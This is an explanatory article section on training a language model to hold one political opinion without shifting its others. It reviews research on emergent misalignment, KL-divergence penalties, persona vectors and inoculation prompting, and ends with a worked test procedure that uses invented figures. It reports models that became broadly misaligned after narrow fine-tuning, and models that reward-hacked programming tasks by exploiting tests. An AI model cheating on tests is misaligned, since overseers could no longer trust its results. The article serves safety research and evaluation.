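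Adding ordinary data, such as answers about debugging a program, does not directly reward the model for keeping its opinion on prisons. Chen and colleagues found substantial spillover even when ordinary instructions outnumbered the slanted examples by 52 to 1. A more targeted mixture would directly reward the model for keeping its other opinions by including questions about prisons, guns and the environment, each paired with the starting model's own answer. Graham and colleagues tested only generic data, not a mixture of this kind.

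### Why a narrow opinion is harder to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training favours a broad change in a model over a narrow one. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, a problem with the same structure as training a model on one political opinion without changing its others.

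Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad medical answers produced a model that gave bad medical advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects made up five-sixths of the data. With 12 good answers for every bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell below 5%.

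What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The training minimised the sum of two terms:

total loss = L(θ) + λ · D(θ)

L(θ) is the usual loss on the training answers. D(θ) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model on text about other subjects. It is 0 when the two models give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. λ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

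So a narrow solution exists, but training doesn't reach it without the penalty. The researchers compared the two solutions and found that the general one fitted the training data better with a smaller change to the weights. Random noise in the learned weights also damaged the general solution less. When they removed the penalty and continued training a narrowly trained model, it became broadly misaligned.

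Training on one issue may change a model's opinions on others because a narrow rule requires the model to learn where the issue ends. Suppose a model is being trained to oppose immigration but keep its other opinions, and a training question asks about wages in a border town. If the model treats this as partly an economic question, it will give the conservative answer a lower probability, and its loss will be higher. A model that answers every question as a conservative avoids this extra loss. If this conjecture is right, questions near the edge of the target issue cause the most spillover, which researchers could test by leaving those questions out of the training data.

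The penalty's effect needs a careful check, because the penalty can leave the general tendency present but too weak to show. At lower values of λ, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but gave them when the researchers scaled up the learned change to the weights.

The penalty would be straightforward to test on political opinions because Chen and colleagues' dataset already has left-leaning and right-leaning answers on six topics. Researchers could train a model on the immigration answers and calculate the penalty on answers from both sides about crime, race and the economy. Leaving out gender and science would show whether the penalty also protects opinions on issues it doesn't cover. The protection did extend further in the medical experiment, where the penalty used advice on other subjects and the test used open questions of a different kind.

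### Supplying the outlook during training

Two other methods are based on the persona explanation. If fine-tuning changes a model's outlook because the outlook helps it predict the training answers, a trainer could supply the outlook during training and remove it afterwards. The weights would then need to change less.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) does this with activations. It compares a model's average activations when the model displays a trait, such as sycophancy, with those when it doesn't, and uses the difference as a direction for that trait. Adding the direction to the activations during fine-tuning pushes the model towards the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. After training, the developer stops adding the direction. The paper reports that this limits unwanted changes in character while largely preserving general ability. The same directions can also flag training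 examples likely to cause such changes.

The persona vectors paper's training sets included political opinions backed by flawed arguments, but the paper tested mainly for malice, sycophancy and fabrication, not for a shift to the left or right. Graham and colleagues mention persona vectors only as future work, as a way to find out whether a single latent identity causes the spillover they observed.

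In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), models learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the tests and then became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment didn't follow. The legitimate-request control in the insecure-code experiment relied on the same principle.

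It is unclear whether inoculation would work for a political opinion, and neither Graham and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried it. Suppose the training prompt says, "Answer as a committed conservative", and the examples all oppose immigration. The instruction accounts for the opposition to immigration just as well as it accounts for a wider conservative outlook, so the model might learn neither and return to its old views on immigration once the instruction is gone. A narrower instruction, such as a request to argue one side of the immigration debate, has the same problem. Inoculation is most promising for traits that the target opinion doesn't require, such as an angry tone.

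Models trained this way also need testing with the instruction present, because a conservative outlook could appear only when a prompt resembles the training data, as misalignment did in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

### A containment procedure

None of these methods is reliable enough to use without testing the result. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a tenants' association has 200 questions with answers supporting rent control and wants an assistant that takes that position. The association scores lean from −1 to +1, and all target shifts below are leftward.

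The association decides what results it will accept before it sees any. The model's position on rent control must shift by at least 0.60 on questions outside the training set. On ten other issues, including guns, immigration and climate policy, the average size of the shift must not exceed 0.10, and its position on any single issue must not shift by more than 0.20. Its answers to questions with no political side may shift by at most 0.05.

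Before the test, the association also decides which opinions belong to the target issue. Someone who supports rent control because poor tenants need protection could reasonably support housing benefits too, so the association treats housing benefits as part of the target and taxation as a separate issue. If it decided this after the test, it would be tempted to call every awkward shift in the model's opinions related.

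**The test needs enough questions per issue.** With 1,000 questions per issue and one answer to each, the standard error of a shift is about 0.03, so the 95% margin of error is about ±0.06. With 100 questions, the margin would be about ±0.20, which is as large as the limit. The margin is smaller for non-political questions because nearly all the answers are neutral.

Before fine-tuning, the association puts five training examples in the starting model's prompt and tells the model to apply them only to housing. If the result met every limit, the association wouldn't need to train the model. A small shift on other issues at this stage wouldn't show that fine-tuning is safe.

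The association trains two copies of the model on supportive answers, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty for changing its positions on five of the ten other issues. As a control, it trains a third copy on balanced answers to the same questions. The balanced answers match the supportive ones in tone and length, because differences in length distorted the first results of Rao and colleagues.

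| Test | Limit | Prompt | Ordinary training | Training with penalty | Balanced control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | At least 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Ten other issues, average size | At most 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ten other issues, largest | At most 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Non-political questions | At most 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The prompt keeps the change mostly to rent control but doesn't shift the model's position on it far enough. Ordinary training shifts that position further than required but exceeds both limits on other issues, with a leakage of 0.32/0.80 = 0.40. The copy trained with the penalty meets all the requirements, with a leakage of 0.06/0.70, or about 0.09. Its largest shift on another issue is 0.13, which is still within the limit after adding the margin of error (0.13 + 0.06 = 0.19).

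Little of the remaining 0.06 can come from the support for rent control, because training on balanced housing answers produced 0.04. Random error alone would produce an average of about 0.025, since sizes can't be negative. Without the balanced control, the association might have kept strengthening the penalty to remove a shift that the slanted answers didn't cause.

**Checks beyond the averages.** The association compares the five issues in the penalty with the five outside it. If the average size of the shift is 0.03 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, the penalty protects new issues less well, and an issue nobody tested could have moved further still. The association also doubles the LoRA correction and repeats the test, since a large shift on guns at double strength would suggest a general lean that was suppressed at normal strength. Finally, it asks eight open questions about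 groups of people, 20 times each. If none of the 160 answers is extreme, the true rate of extreme answers to those questions could still be as high as about 2%.

The association should test the copy that people will use, because training runs vary and a pass applies only to the weights tested. If a copy fails, the association can strengthen the penalty, rewrite the answers in the plainer tone of an assistant, or apply the LoRA correction only to housing questions. It should keep a separate set of questions for the final decision, because a developer who adjusts the training after every failure will eventually pass the same test by chance.
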